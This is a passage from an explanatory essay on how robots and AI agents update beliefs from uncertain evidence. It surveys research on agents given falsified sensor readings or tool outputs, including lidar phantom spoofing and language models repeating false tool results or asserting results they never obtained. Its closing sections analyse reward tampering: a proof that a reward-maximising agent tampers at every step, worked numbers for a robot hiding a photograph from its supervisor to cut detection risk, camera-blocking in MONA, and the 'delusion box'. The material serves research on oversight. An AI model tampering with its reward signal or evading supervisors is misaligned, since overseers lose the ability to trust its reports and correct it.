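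| Probability of a parcel for a robot that | After one image | After two images from one camera | After the gripper then closes on air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on "there is a parcel" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions on "the camera shows a parcel" and ignores the possible fault | 0.98 | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
| Conditions on "the camera shows a parcel" and allows for the fault | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

The robot that ignores the fault can still recover, but it would need three empty grips in a row before it thought the shelf was more likely empty than not. It was right about what the camera showed, but it mistakenly treated two images with a common cause as independent evidence.

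This suggests that an agent should condition only on the appearance, not on the fact. Rescorla observes that scientists instead condition on claims about the outside world that could be false, such as instrument readings, fossil distributions and interest rates. He defends this practice as an idealisation that has proved useful in many fields, and looks for a way to undo the certainties it creates.

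His proposal in the 2024 paper uses the fact that the formula for conditioning divides by P(E), so it gives no answer when P(E) is zero. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov developed a more general theory of conditional probability that does give answers in such cases. Statisticians already need it for continuous quantities, because any exact value, such as the exact velocity of an asteroid, usually has probability zero. An agent that conditions on something it had given probability zero can lose a certainty. However, its ordinary probabilities no longer determine what it should believe afterwards, so it needs some further conditional probabilities from the start. The proposal also doesn't help with the gripper, because the robot always gave an empty grip a positive probability, and conditioning on something with a positive probability leaves every certainty in place.

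### Evidence that nobody can put into words

Richard Jeffrey doubted that an agent always has a proposition to condition on. He says in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae* that his view of probability grew out of the "teenage logical positivism" that took him to Chicago to study with Carnap, but he came to reject the idea that observation supplies a protocol sentence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), he wrote that the senses are "not telegraph lines on which the external world sends observation sentences".

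Jeffrey's example, which he took from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, she gives Gielgud about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but she can't say what it was, and she wouldn't recognise the immensely long sentence needed to describe it. He thought we recognise friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same way.

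Jeffrey argued that an agent who conditions only on what she has just become certain of, such as "I heard a man's voice", leaves out too much. In an example of Rescorla's, someone sees a vase in dim light. Beforehand, they give a probability of 0.25 to the vase being blue, 0.25 to green and 0.5 to some other colour. After a glimpse, they are sure that it is blue or green, and 99% sure that it is green. The only new certainty is "blue or green", and conditioning on that would give green a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.99.

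Jeffrey's own rule starts from the new probabilities that experience has produced. Let p stand for the old probabilities and q for the new ones, and let E range over a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, here "the reader is Olivier" and "the reader is Gielgud". Then for any other proposition H,

q(H) = the sum, over every E, of q(E) × p(H given E).

Jeffrey's H was "the reader loved Vivien Leigh", the actress who married Olivier. Suppose the listener gives H a probability of 0.9 if the reader is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Hearing the record lowers her probability for H from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. If she had become certain that the reader was Gielgud, Jeffrey's rule would have given 0.1, the same answer as ordinary conditioning.

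The rule is correct only if q(H given E) equals p(H given E) for every E, which is called the rigidity condition. It holds here because the sound of the voice changes the listener's opinion about who is reading but not her opinion about whom either man loved. Jeffrey didn't claim that the condition always holds, and he regarded the rule as unjustified where it fails.

### Where Jeffrey's rule goes wrong

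Rigidity fails in the warehouse if the robot treats the image as the listener treats the voice. Suppose the robot raises its probability that there is a parcel from 0.5 to 0.89 without conditioning on anything. Before the image, the presence of a parcel was independent of whether the camera was stuck. Rigidity preserves that independence, so the robot still gives a stuck camera a probability of 10%, and it stays at 0.89 for the parcel even if a technician then reports that the camera is stuck. If the robot had conditioned on the image, it would have raised the probability of a stuck camera to 18%, and after the report it would correctly return to 0.5 for the parcel.

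Jonathan Weisberg objected to Jeffrey's rule using the example of a jelly bean that looks red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who learns the lighting is tricky should change their opinion about the bean's colour if they have already looked at the bean, but not if they haven't. Jeffrey's rule can't produce that result when it is applied to "there is a red jelly bean".

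It could if the robot applied the rule to a finer set of possibilities, such as the four combinations of parcel or no parcel with a stuck or a working camera. But the robot would then need four new probabilities, and the obvious way to get them is the camera calculation that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. Jeffrey knew that his rule can fit any change of belief if the possibilities are divided finely enough, and wrote that using it this way "is simply to start over from scratch".

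Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, concludes from failures of rigidity that conditioning methods are tools for judgment, not valid rules of inference. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, find that Jeffrey's rule violates the principle that an agent should make its beliefs as accurate as possible, unless rigidity holds. Ordinary conditioning is also rigid, and Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this rigidity is a mistake when an agent learns both that E is true and something about what made it true. For instance, a robot might see a parcel in its camera image and also notice that the shadows haven't moved since morning. If it conditions only on "the camera shows a parcel", it ignores the evidence that the image may be old.

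Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that the rule can move an agent away from the truth even when rigidity holds. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample that is either strain A or strain B. Each part of strain A has a 75% chance of showing a characteristic that every part of strain B shows. The sample is strain B, but Freya starts with a probability of 0.5 for each strain. She inspects 40 different parts with a poor instrument, and each time she is 70% sure that she has seen the characteristic. It is present every time, yet Jeffrey's rule raises her probability for strain A to 0.60 after one inspection, 0.80 after five and 0.99 after forty.

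This happens because before the first inspection she expected to find the characteristic with a probability of 0.875, the average of 0.75 and 1. Moving down to 0.7 therefore counts, under the rule, as evidence that the characteristic is absent, which favours strain A. Even if she starts out 99% sure of strain B, two inspections bring her down to 53%. Strain B ends up ahead only if she is usually more than 87.5% sure of what she sees.

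Trpin concludes that agents in Freya's position should not use Jeffrey's rule. But the problem may be the 0.7 rather than the rule. In Jeffrey's rule, q(E) should be the agent's probability for E after she has taken everything into account, including what she expected to see. If 0.7 measures only how strongly the instrument favours the characteristic, Freya has put the wrong number into the formula. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot, since an image program often produces a score such as 0.7 instead of a plain yes or no.

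Virtual evidence avoids the mistake by recording the strength of the evidence instead of the opinion it leads to. The computer scientist Judea Pearl championed this method, and Jeffrey also came to favour it. The agent multiplies its odds on a proposition by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the experience is if the proposition is true than if it is false. The listener who moved from 0.5 to 0.9 had evidence of 9 to 1 for Gielgud. If she had started at 0.2, hearing the same voice would have taken her to 0.69. Demski and Pace suggest that people trained in Bayesian methods find this easier to accept than an unexplained jump to 90%. If Freya's instrument gives evidence of 7 to 3 for the characteristic at each of forty inspections, virtual evidence makes her 99.8% sure of strain B, which is the correct answer.

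Updating by likelihood ratios also makes the order of the evidence irrelevant. Under Jeffrey's rule, if one experience sets the probability of a parcel to 0.9 and another sets it to 0.3, the robot ends with whichever probability was set last. If the experiences instead supply likelihood ratios of 9 to 1 for a parcel and 7 to 3 against, a robot that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.79 in either order. Jeffrey worked on making successive updates independent of order. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, notes that Jeffrey's published account contains a subtle error, which he corrected but never discussed in print.

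Virtual evidence doesn't solve the problem of the stuck camera, however. One image favours a parcel by 8.4 to 1. A robot that multiplies by 8.4 again for a second image from the same camera reaches a probability of 0.99, when the right answer is 0.91. The robot needs to know that the two images share a possible fault, and a likelihood ratio for a single image doesn't contain that information.

### Does a machine need uncertain observations?

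Jeffrey's objection may apply to people but not to machines, because a robot can store every bit it receives, while the listener can't describe what she heard. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, presents this disagreement in his essay "Radical Probabilism" (2020) as a dialogue between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist", who holds that every rational change of belief comes from conditioning on something certain.

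In Demski's dialogue between a dogmatist and Jeffrey, the dogmatist sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. When asked what he is certain of, he suggests the light reaching his retinas, then the activity of individual retinal cells, then the retina's output. Jeffrey rejects all three because people have no detailed knowledge of the light, the retina processes its cells' activity before sending anything on, and the optic nerve is a noisy channel. The dogmatist may be certain that he had an experience, but that doesn't explain why he is 80% confident rather than 20%.

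The dogmatist then turns to machines. He accepts that a camera can be wrong and that its connection to the main system can be noisy. But he thinks that once the bits enter the main system, the system can be certain of them and reason about what caused them. For an engineer, the bits would play the role that the given played for Lewis. To deal with faults inside the main system, he would run the same computation on separate hardware and compare the results. Demski's Jeffrey answers that this checking becomes part of the system's reasoning, so the boundary between the system and its inputs is less clear than it seemed.

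In the comments, one reader proposes a precise version of the dogmatist's view. The agent should condition on "my inference program received a message reporting A" rather than on A itself, and should allow for the chance of receiving that message when A is false. Demski replies that the agent's model must then include everything that could go wrong between the world and the message. The reader thinks this only means adding a step or two to the model, but Demski thinks it is harder because no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains it. He admits that he hasn't seen Jeffrey explain how to build a system without a boundary.

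In the warehouse, certainty about the bits does no harm. The robot whose probability of a parcel fell from 0.91 to 0.34 when its gripper closed on air was certain throughout that it had received two images of a parcel. Where the engineer draws the boundary also makes little difference, as long as the model includes the noise outside it. Suppose the camera never sticks, but its cable reverses one message in a thousand. If the robot conditions on the cable's output and allows for these reversals, its probability of a parcel after one image is 0.979, compared with 0.980 if it could condition on what the camera sent.

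The lack of a clean boundary does matter if something goes wrong after the bits arrive. If a memory fault changes "empty" to "parcel" and the robot treats its memory as certain, it can't correct the error even after reading an accurate backup log. It could treat the stored record as a signal that may be false, but then it has to be certain of something else, such as what it is reading from memory now. Jeffrey's approach avoids that regress by letting the robot be, say, 99.9% sure of the record. But some part of the machine still has to produce the 99.9%. As the dogmatist argues in the dialogue, a camera doesn't supply uncertain evidence unless someone designs it to.

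Demski sides with Jeffrey mainly because agents can also change their beliefs by thinking, without any new observation. For example, a quick test can make it very likely that a large number is prime, but it gives the agent nothing obvious to condition on. That is a good reason to want a more general theory of belief, but it doesn't show that a robot should be uncertain about which image it received.

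A fault that the designer never thought of is the more serious difficulty for both sides. A robot that doesn't consider the possibility of a stuck camera will be overconfident whether it conditions on the image or moves straight to a new probability for the parcel. Another comment on the essay suggests adding an "I don't know" hypothesis, which gives some fixed probability to any observation. Suppose that the robot that ignores the fault gives this hypothesis a 1% prior, and that under it every image, every grip and the parcel's presence are independent 50/50 events. After two images and one empty grip, the probability of "I don't know" has risen only to 5%, and the robot is still 97% sure of the parcel. After three empty grips, the probability of "I don't know" has reached 58%. The robot then has good reason to distrust its model, but the hypothesis doesn't identify the camera as the source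 of the problem.

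## Do trained agents believe falsified sensor readings and tool outputs?

The warehouse robot could allow for a stuck camera because an engineer had programmed in how often cameras stick. A neural network that learns a policy by trial and error starts without that information. Suppose it trains on a million deliveries in which the camera is always accurate. A policy that checks the image against the gripper's touch sensor earns no more reward than one that relies on the image alone, and slightly less if comparing takes time. Training therefore doesn't favour checking the image, and the robot's response to a photograph in front of the lens is a by-product of whatever else it has learned.

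Language model agents are better placed to recognize false inputs, because their training text includes plenty about broken instruments and outdated websites and they can often work out what a tool should have returned. Researchers have tested both kinds of system by falsifying their inputs from outside, so the agent has no part in the deception.

### Control policies with falsified observations

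The standard model for such tests comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). When the environment is in state s, an adversary shows the agent a different state, ν(s), chosen from a permitted set of states that are usually close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the action takes effect in s. In the paper's example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The adversary always picks the most damaging observation, whereas observation errors in a partially observable Markov decision process occur with fixed probabilities.

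A policy that is optimal with accurate observations can do very badly when an adversary falsifies them. Zhang and colleagues built a world with three states in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the adversary makes the states look like one another. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations. They also proved that in some worlds no policy is best in every state against the strongest adversary.

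Another of their results limits the damage. Let D be the largest difference between the action probabilities that a policy gives for a true state and for a permitted false one, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The adversary can then reduce the policy's expected total reward by at most α × D, where

α = 2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest possible reward)

and γ is the discount factor. The guarantee is weak in practice. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. But two discounted totals can't differ by more than 200 in that case, so the formula is informative only if D is below about 0.01. Its main use was to suggest a training method, which penalises the policy whenever a small change in the observation changes its action.

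An agent that hasn't been trained to resist falsified observations can lose every point in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on attacked images raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5. They found that mixing falsified observations into training often makes it unstable or leaves the policy open to stronger attacks. Their penalty worked better, and in several environments it improved performance even with no adversary.

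Later researchers also trained the adversary that falsifies the observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the adversary against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed adversary. Policies trained without an adversary remain vulnerable. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), such a policy controls a simulated robot called HalfCheetah well when observations are accurate, but much worse under strong attack.

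The strength of the falsification in training matters too. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If its observations are completely false while it is on the bridge, it can't learn to cross however long it trains, but if they are only slightly off, it doesn't learn to cope with false ones. The paper's method adjusts the attack to the situation so that the task stays solvable. The resulting policies coped with a wider range of attacks than policies trained against attacks of a fixed strength.

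These policies probably do not hold beliefs at all. Many go straight from an observation to an action, with no separate estimate of the state that could be wrong. The penalty teaches them to act the same way on a true reading and a slightly false one, not to doubt a sensor. This training would not protect the warehouse robot from a photograph of a parcel, because the photograph looks very different from an empty shelf.

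### Phantom objects in lidar data

Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, and use a neural network to find objects in the cloud. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tests coordinated camera and lidar spoofing. The researchers added the points that a nonexistent object would have produced and passed the data to PointPillars, a widely used detection network. It reported the phantom object in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%), including 176 of 200 attempts with phantom vehicles. In one scene, the network correctly detected a car with nobody beside it. After the researchers added the points, it detected the same car and a pedestrian.

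This is a belief error in the same plain sense as the robot's error in the illusion experiments of Medici and colleagues, except that this system learned its rule for reading the signal. PointPillars uses only lidar points, so the figure shows how often a false object passes as real in one sensor. A camera could expose the false object if its errors were independent of the lidar's, which is why the attack falsifies the data from both.

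A wrong detection does not always lead to a wrong action. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, traces how spoofed lidar can hide a real object. If the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data, the object is missing from the result, the planner makes a route without it, and the car may crash. The outcome depends partly on how continuous the spoofing is and how close the object is. Some published attacks are also hard to carry out. *Navigating Threats* (2024), another survey, describes a laser attack that its inventors had tested only in simulation, and judges it highly impractical on real roads.

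### Language models with a faulty tool

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, the size of the number or its sign, so (2 + 3) × 5 might come out as 21, 205 or −25. With no warning and no request to reason first, GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the problems correctly, GPT-4 76% and Gemini 1.5 84%. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short note that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify the calculator's output, raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

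Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 79% of the time, so it rejected at least 58% of the wrong outputs. It could often recognise a wrong number that it would have copied if asked for the answer.

Newer models still miss many false results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning) on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings that included a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. Sometimes it returned an error message, and sometimes a normal-looking result with false content, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list, such as a directory listing, with an item missing.

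The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with false content, and 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. If false alarms are equally common when the content is false, the models actually noticed about 44% of the false results. Another language model made these judgments from what the agent wrote next, and it agreed with a human reader in 86% of the cases they both coded. The versions with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the others, though they changed their plans more often. Telling the models to check every result made no difference to detection.

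An agent that misses a tool error can confidently give a false answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent asserting a specific result it never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the bad data before retrying anything.

The largest recent comparison is by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models with three tools and falsified what each tool returned:

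- A web search returned results rewritten to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. The models gave the false answer in 68.0% of runs on average.
- A second language model, acting as an assistant, returned a document summary with one false main claim. The models repeated the claim in 40.1% of cases.
- A program that runs code returned numbers multiplied or divided by a fixed factor, sometimes with the sign reversed. The models gave a false number in 35.5% of runs.

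For questions a model had answered correctly without a tool, the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a falsified search. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the search results gave a less plausible answer taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

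Yang and colleagues also ran the plausible search test on four larger models, with 90 questions.

| Model | Gave the false answer | Gave it after answering correctly without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The uncertainty is large, about ten percentage points or more either way, so the table doesn't rank the four models.

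Not all of these answers are failures of reasoning. Models are given search partly because their memory goes out of date, so a model that remembers one chancellor and finds several pages naming another has good reason to change its mind. Trusting a tool can be justified even in arithmetic. If a model gets 93% of problems right without a tool and real code executors err once in a thousand runs, then when the two disagree, the executor is right about 75 times as often as the model. The model believes something false in the experiment because the experimenters have made the tool far less reliable than such tools usually are. Trusting the tool is harder to justify when its result is absurd or easy to check.

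### When the model can check the result

Whether a model accepts a false tool output depends heavily on whether it can redo the work itself. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, had models solve school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. The errors were small, often only 1 or 2. Claude Opus 4.8 used the wrong value in 43 (9%) of the 460 cases where the researchers could tell whether it had. In 260 cases it continued with the correct value without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Meta's older Llama-3.1-70B used the wrong value in 100 (63%) of 159 cases.

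Adeniji and colleagues then gave five models with openly available weights a chemistry task that required looking up the energies of molecules, which a model can't work out without a tool. The models used a false value in 681 of 702 cases, or 97%, and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. They also used the calculator's wrong results 63% of the time, compared with 11% on arithmetic, and never repeated a calculation in the chemistry task. The errors differed somewhat in form between the two tasks, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a model that catches a calculator's mistakes in simple sums may not catch them with numbers like −46.2465.

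Misleading search results can hurt an agent's performance more than having no results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents with accurate results, no results and misleading ones. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with misleading ones. The low score shows that the agent failed to fall back on what it knew, but it doesn't prove that the agent believed what it read, since passages on the wrong subject can also leave an agent with no answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, recovered most of its score when only the early results were misleading.

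*ToolGate* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change of belief, because agents that work with images answered the same question before and after a tool call. When the first answer was right and the tool was wrong, the agents switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

Models can also rely on tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports an audit of more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. When a model's reasoning conflicted with a tool's output, the model kept its own reasoning more than half the time. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved such a conflict. So models do not consistently accept tool outputs, and the rates above depend heavily on the task and on how the falsehood looks.

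### Stating a doubt and using the result anyway

An agent may fail to detect a falsehood, or it may notice something wrong and act on the false result anyway. Counting wrong answers can't distinguish these cases, so Yang and colleagues read the written reasoning behind runs that ended in the false answer. Two Qwen models make their full reasoning available.

| Model and tool | Runs that ended in the false answer | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Final answer warns the user |
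|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think, code executor | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code executor | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

The smaller model attempted 300 problems three times each with the falsified code executor. In 259 of these 900 runs, its reasoning contained the correct value but it gave the user a false one. For search, failure to notice explains more of the errors, since the reasoning often mentions no conflict. These counts include doubts about rounding or formatting, and a model can mention the correct value without accepting it. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 4.1% of such runs with the executor. Its rates may be low partly because OpenAI, like Google, releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which can leave out such mentions.

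The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of three models, recorded just after the first result from the code executor arrived. In more than 99% of pairs, the classifier gave the falsified result a higher score than the correct one. The models therefore carried information that distinguished the two, even when they went on to use the false number. This doesn't show that they represented it as false, because multiplying every number in an output can leave other traces that a classifier could have detected, such as an unusual number of decimal places.

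When a model states a doubt about the executor's output but still gives that output as its answer, the error is hard to classify. The model may have weighed the output against its own calculation and wrongly concluded that the executor was more likely to be right, which is a belief error. Or it may have taken its task to be reporting the output, since it was instructed to use the executor. In that case the answer is false, but we can't tell from it what the model believes.

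Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false numbers, either as output from a code executor or as information from the user. The models adopted the numbers in 40.2% of cases when they came from the executor and 1.8% when they came from the user, so the models could evidently reject false numbers that they accepted from a tool. This fits both explanations, because a code executor normally deserves more trust than a user's arithmetic, and the two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool to call.

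Instructions make models somewhat less likely to adopt false results. Telling the six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for the executor and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption for search more, to 67.6%, but also made them reject some correct results. Training three models on pairs of responses to the same false search result, favouring the response that resisted it, had less effect, reducing adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points.

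*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) found that models given falsified tool results did better when they were required to check their answers than when checking was optional. Two Claude models solved 31 mathematics problems, with at most one tool result falsified in each problem. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 81.5% for Sonnet 5. Both returned to 100% when they had to reconsider every answer before submitting it. When they were instead offered a separate reviewer, they called it in 7 of 54 cases and accuracy stayed near 80%. The test was small, and the problems were easy enough to solve without tools. The tool also worked correctly on the second try, so a model could recover by repeating the call without noticing that the first result was false.

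In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents that answer questions about tables of data. They falsified the tools' outputs but left the tables intact, so an agent might read that store A had the highest revenue when the table showed store B. In one common agent framework, GPT-5.4-mini adopted the false numerical answer without checking it in 79% of the runs where it received one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26%. In a separate experiment, agents that had received false evidence reviewed their work. They reached the right answer in 47 of 48 reviews when the new evidence was accurate, but in none when the tool falsified the relevant evidence again.

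## Why would an agent that is not mistaken tamper with its signal?

In the tests just described, someone else falsified the signal, and the agent might or might not notice. If the robot itself holds a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera, it may not be deceived. It can know that the shelf is empty and also predict, correctly, that the reward program will give a high reward for the image. If it chooses its actions to maximise the observed reward R(o), only that prediction matters to its choice. Whether training produces agents that maximise reward is a separate question, but Africa and Ting prove that such an agent will tamper at every step if three assumptions hold.

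### A proof that tampering wins

The proof separates actions by how they affect the observation. A task-focused action affects it only by changing the state. Putting a parcel on the shelf, for example, changes the image only by changing the shelf. A tampering action affects the observation directly. However, if the robot hangs up a photograph and leaves it there, the photograph becomes part of the state, so hanging it counts as task-focused. The robot has to hold the photograph up again at every step for the action to count as tampering.

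The three assumptions, applied to the warehouse, are:

- Holding up the photograph brings an expected reward of 1, the highest possible, whatever is on the shelf.
- No task-focused action brings an expected reward above some limit that is less than 1. Let the limit be 0.8, perhaps because customers keep collecting parcels and the shelf is empty a fifth of the time.
- The robot can hold up the photograph in any state.

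The proof uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward counts for nine tenths as much if it comes one step later.

1. A robot that tampers at every step collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.
2. No reward is higher than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 10. Tampering forever is therefore as good as any plan can be, from any starting state.
3. Suppose the robot instead does one step of honest work and then whatever is best. It gets at most 0.8 now. The best plan from the next step on is worth 10 at that point, which is 9 now. The total is at most 9.8.
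4. The difference is at least 0.2, which is 1 minus the limit on task reward. The discount factor cancels out, so the result is the same for patient and impatient agents.

Even a single honest step lowers the total, and honest work forever is worth at most 0.8/(1 − 0.9), or 8.

The robot's beliefs about the shelf don't affect whether it tampers. Tampering is the better choice for the robot in every state, so it is also the better choice whatever probabilities the robot gives to those states. The robot holds up the photograph whether it is certain the shelf is empty or certain it is full. A second camera or a better gripper would improve its beliefs without changing what it does.

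The conclusion depends on the agent always being able to tamper, giving up nothing by doing so, and receiving full reward for it. A warehouse meets these conditions less well than the setting Africa and Ting tested next, in which language models grade their own answers. They chose that setting to meet the conditions, since a model can always give itself full marks.

### Risk, delay and cost

Suppose that each step of tampering carries a 5% chance that a supervisor notices and cuts off all later reward. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. The value V of permanent tampering now satisfies

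V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V,

which gives about 6.9. Honest work is still worth 8, so it wins.

Tampering for one step gains the robot 0.2 more reward than honest work, but it risks all the reward the robot could get from honest work afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. Tampering is worthwhile only if the risk of losing that reward is below 0.2/7.2, or about 2.8%. A robot that is bad at its job has less to lose: if honest work yields only 0.5 per step, the threshold rises to 11%.

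Delay can also make tampering unattractive. If the robot has to spend three steps without reward fetching the photograph, discounting reduces ten units of reward to 7.3, and the robot does better to keep working. A higher discount factor weakens this deterrent but strengthens the other one.

| Discount factor | Value of honest work | Break-even risk per step of tampering | Longest unpaid trip worth making for a risk-free photograph |
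|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 25% | None |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2.8% | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.25% | 22 steps |

A patient agent is easier to deter with the threat of losing future reward, but it will also put more effort into setting up the tampering.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which this second effect appears. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the episode continues and it can score with both boxes. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera, while agents that planned only a short way ahead, with an added reward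 to guide them towards the intended result, pushed in one box. The agents were produced by value iteration, which computes the best action for each state of the grid, so the tampering involved no false belief about where the boxes were.

The threat of losing future reward also weakens as a job nears a known end, because less future reward remains to be lost. With the 5% risk and a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to work honestly until seven steps remain and then tamper. The robot may also be able to lower the risk. If spending one step without reward to hide the photograph from the supervisor cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, hiding and then tampering is worth about 8.3, which is again more than honest work.

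A designer could instead penalize tampering. In the example, any penalty above 0.2 per step makes honest work the better choice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested such a penalty on trained agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for finishing and for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. One action reset all three needs to zero. This is tampering, because it changes the numbers used to compute the reward without any of the activity those numbers are meant to track.

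The assumption that tampering keeps yielding reward fails here. The agent earns this reward only by reducing its needs, so it can never collect more of it than the level at which they started, 0.75 in total, however often it presses reset. Under the best plans, the agent therefore presses reset once or twice and still reaches the goal. On every layout that Metoyer sampled, such a plan was worth at least 1.46. Yet agents trained with a standard algorithm learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs when they had the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents with the reset action earned about 0.7, and their choices stayed close to random. A proof about the best policy doesn't predict what a learning algorithm will find, and here the learned behaviour was worse than the optimum by both the designer's standard and the agent's own reward.

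With a penalty of 0.01 per press of reset, the agents still failed in 17 of 20 runs, but raising it to 0.1 got them to do the task in all 20. In a simplified version of the world, the best policy stops pressing reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The penalty was easy to apply because each press was a labelled action that the program could count. To penalize the warehouse robot for using the photograph, a designer would need a way to detect the photograph without relying on the camera it fools.

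### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what different kinds of ideal agent would do if they could choose their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action goes to the outside world as usual, and the other is a small program that the box runs to turn the world's output into what the agent observes. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. The agents are idealised planners that consider every computable environment consistent with their history, and they differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

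The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward number in its observation, so it programs the box to replace that number with 1. Ring and Orseau give a bound on how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and suppose it can get a reward of 0.8 per step without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Ignoring it gives at most 0.8p + (1 − p), assuming that a world without a box would give full reward. The agent therefore uses the box once p passes 1/1.2, or about 83%, if not before.

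The goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1, once, when it achieves its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Ring and Orseau define the goal entirely in terms of observations, so despite its name, the agent is closer to the image-seeking robot than to the parcel-seeking one. If the box could produce the required observation in one step and getting it without the box would take five, a 7% chance that the box exists would be enough for the agent to try to use it.

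The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation. It sets the box to produce monotonous observations, which it can predict without error.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can through its observations. The box's output comes from a program the agent wrote, so the agent learns little from it about the outside world. The agent will not use the box consistently, because that would cut off the observations it learns most from. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must be unable to produce truly random observations. Random noise is always unpredictable, so it would score well by this agent's measure while teaching it nothing useful. A trained system has had a similar problem. Metoyer recounts that Burda and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and an action that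 changed the channel, and the television drastically slowed its learning.

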